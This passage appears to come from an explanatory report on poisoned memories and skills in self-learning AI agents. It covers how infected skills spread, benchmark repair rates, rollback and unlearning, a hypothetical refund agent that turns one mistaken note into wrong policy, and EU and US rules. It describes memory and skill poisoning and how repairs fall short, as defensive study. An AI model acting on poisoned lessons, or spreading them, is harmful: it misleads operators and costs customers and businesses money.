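In this formula, q is how many times per round the agent retrieves an infected skill, c is the chance of copying the pattern each time, and φ is the share of new skills that survive the next replacement. If an infected skill is retrieved four times, copied 30% of the time and half the copies survive, the product ρ is 0.6 and the infection dies out. With eight retrievals, ρ is 1.2 and the infection grows. Qwen3 wrote general-purpose skills that were often retrieved in unrelated tasks, so q stayed high. The formula wrongly predicted growth for DeepSeek-V4, the model that copied most readily, because its skills were narrow and competed with one another for retrieval. An operator therefore can't assume that a problem will fade once its source is gone.

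### How often repairs succeed

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *MemSecBench*. They planted false memories in 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model, using 310 cases. They then gave each poisoned agent a neutral request to repair its memory, without telling it which item was false. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

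The repair rate depended heavily on the program around the model. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw made a complete repair in 93% of cases and Hermes in 24%. Each combination ran once per case, and most of the results were judged by a language model that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. The repair also started right after the false memory was written, before the agent had built anything on it. Repairing an agent that has relied on a false memory for weeks is probably harder.

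Repair is easier when the bad item is already known. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the known item and repeating the search restored clean behaviour in more than 90% of the responses the item had corrupted. Otherwise, a system has to act on suspicion and will suppress some harmless memories too. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested a method that weakens suspicious memories and later restores those that seem harmless. Without the restoring step, a health-records agent's accuracy was 67%, compared with 85% at the best setting.

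Repairing skills has a similar drawback. Chen and colleagues report that SafeEvolve, which rewrites unsafe skills and retires those linked to bad outcomes, reduced harm carried into new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. Success on useful tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%.

Such measurements are still rare. In their October 2026 survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found that research concentrates on what enters an agent's state, how the agent uses it and how to block immediate harm. There is little evidence on repairing derived items or on whether an agent stays safe once it starts learning again. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed included any rollback mechanism, and that none reported how well recovery from corruption worked or what resources it required. *MemSecBench* and a few other recent studies have begun to provide such measurements.

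Recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack because it has to close every route the attack could take, not just one. If 20 items carry a bad lesson and each repair independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 20 are clean is about 36%.

An agent may not have recovered even if a search no longer returns the bad item. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemCut, a benchmark that also gives a reader the surviving items directly and checks whether they still reveal the deleted information. Another benchmark, Bemula, tests whether an agent relearns what it was asked to forget. Chen and colleagues propose letting the agent learn again for a stated number of updates and then repeating the same safety tests.

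### Restoring or correcting the weights

If the bad lesson is in the model's weights, the operator can restore a version saved before the training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This also removes every good update made since that version.

The operator can recover some of the loss by retraining the restored model on the later data without the bad examples. That takes computing time, and the remaining data may not be clean. For example, the refund agent's mistaken note could have influenced many later conversations that never mentioned it.

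Unlearning tries to remove the lesson from the current model instead, but Ding and colleagues' review describes several problems with it. When training has several stages, the result depends on their order, so matching a model that never saw the data requires the full training history. Rephrased questions can bring back information the model had supposedly forgotten. A dishonest provider can pass a check for unlearning while keeping the data. An operator can use unlearning to reduce a known problem, but should keep the saved version in case unlearning fails.

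### Actions that have already happened

Restoring an agent to its state before an update doesn't reverse what it did after the update. It can't unsend an email, undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger, or recover a refund that the customer has spent.

*MemTX* (2026) handles each affected item according to its type. In its refund example, the system revokes a false belief about who is eligible, sets aside a customer profile derived from it, and flags any refund already paid as an effect it can't undo. If a tool's actions are reversible, the system records that somebody should compensate for them. It labels each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, which doesn't suit a payment that the shop can cancel only until the bank settles it. Like MemoRepair, it can only repair what it has recorded.

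Rollback can also cause new harm. Suppose the refund agent refunds a customer for a kettle, and the shop then restores the agent to its state from an hour earlier, when the refund was still pending. The agent may pay the customer again. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent often words its requests slightly differently, so the receiving system treats them as new. The shop therefore needs a record of completed payments that rollback doesn't change, and the restored agent must check it before paying anyone.

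### A bad note from day 3 to day 20

Suppose that on day 3 an employee approves a late refund because the courier lost the first parcel. The agent notes only that late refunds are fine for customers who have waited a long time. On day 6 it uses the note to write a skill for late returns, and on day 11 it copies a step from that skill into another for delivery complaints. On day 15 the developer releases a new version of the model, trained on recent conversations, 40 of which were shaped by the two skills. An auditor notices the pattern on day 20.

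The shop should first pause learning and withdraw the affected items without deleting them, because the links between them are evidence. It then has to deal with much more than the note.

| What to find | What to remove or repair | What to re-test |
|---|---|---|
| The note, its paraphrases and copies in other agents' memories | Withdraw them all; write a correct note that mentions the lost parcel | Late claims with and without a lost parcel, in varied wording |
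| Both skills and anything built on them | Rebuild them from the policy and valid cases | Each skill alone, both together, and ordinary returns |
| Summaries, search indexes and saved plans | Rebuild them without the note | Whether any search still returns the old rule |
| The 40 conversations, their ratings and the day-15 model | Restore the previous model; remove the conversations and ratings from the training data; retrain if needed | Late claims with an empty memory, then the full safety evaluation |
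| Refunds and messages since day 3 | Correct what can still be corrected; record the rest | Whether the restored agent repeats a completed payment |

Testing the model with its memory emptied of notes and skills helps locate the fault. If the day-15 model still pays late claims more often than its predecessor, training has probably built the habit into its weights. If it doesn't, the stored text is more likely the cause, though the model may still respond more strongly to such notes than its predecessor did.

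When the tests look good, the shop can let the agent learn again, perhaps for 50 updates, and then repeat the tests. The agent could relearn the lesson even if the repair was complete, because customers who heard about the late refunds may keep asking for them and reward the agent when it pays. The shop should also record which places it couldn't inspect, such as a supplier's agent that received a copy of the skill.

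### EU and US rules for products that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

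Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This exemption suits a planned retraining process better than an agent that writes its own skills, since nobody can list those skills beforehand. The provider might instead describe limits on what the agent may learn, but the article doesn't specify how precise such a description must be.

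Neither article sets a maximum drift or a re-test interval, or explains how to remove items derived from a bad update. The wording on feedback loops concerns biased outputs, so it is less clear how it applies to an agent that gradually becomes too willing to comply. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be high-risk.

The Act originally set application dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers can find the dates now in force in the consolidated text.

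Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the methods for developing, testing and releasing them. The changes should be specific and few enough to test. They may be automatic and may differ between hospitals or patients.

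The law also guards against gradual drift between products. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has such a plan must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. This resembles a fixed reference version, but it applies to clearing new devices and doesn't require continuous comparison while a device is in use.

The plans apply only to medical devices, and the guidance is not binding. It mainly covers changes that a manufacturer can specify and validate beforehand, so it offers little help with tracing a bad note through an agent's memory. A hospital assistant that invented its own procedures would be hard to fit into such a plan unless the manufacturer first limited what those procedures could do.
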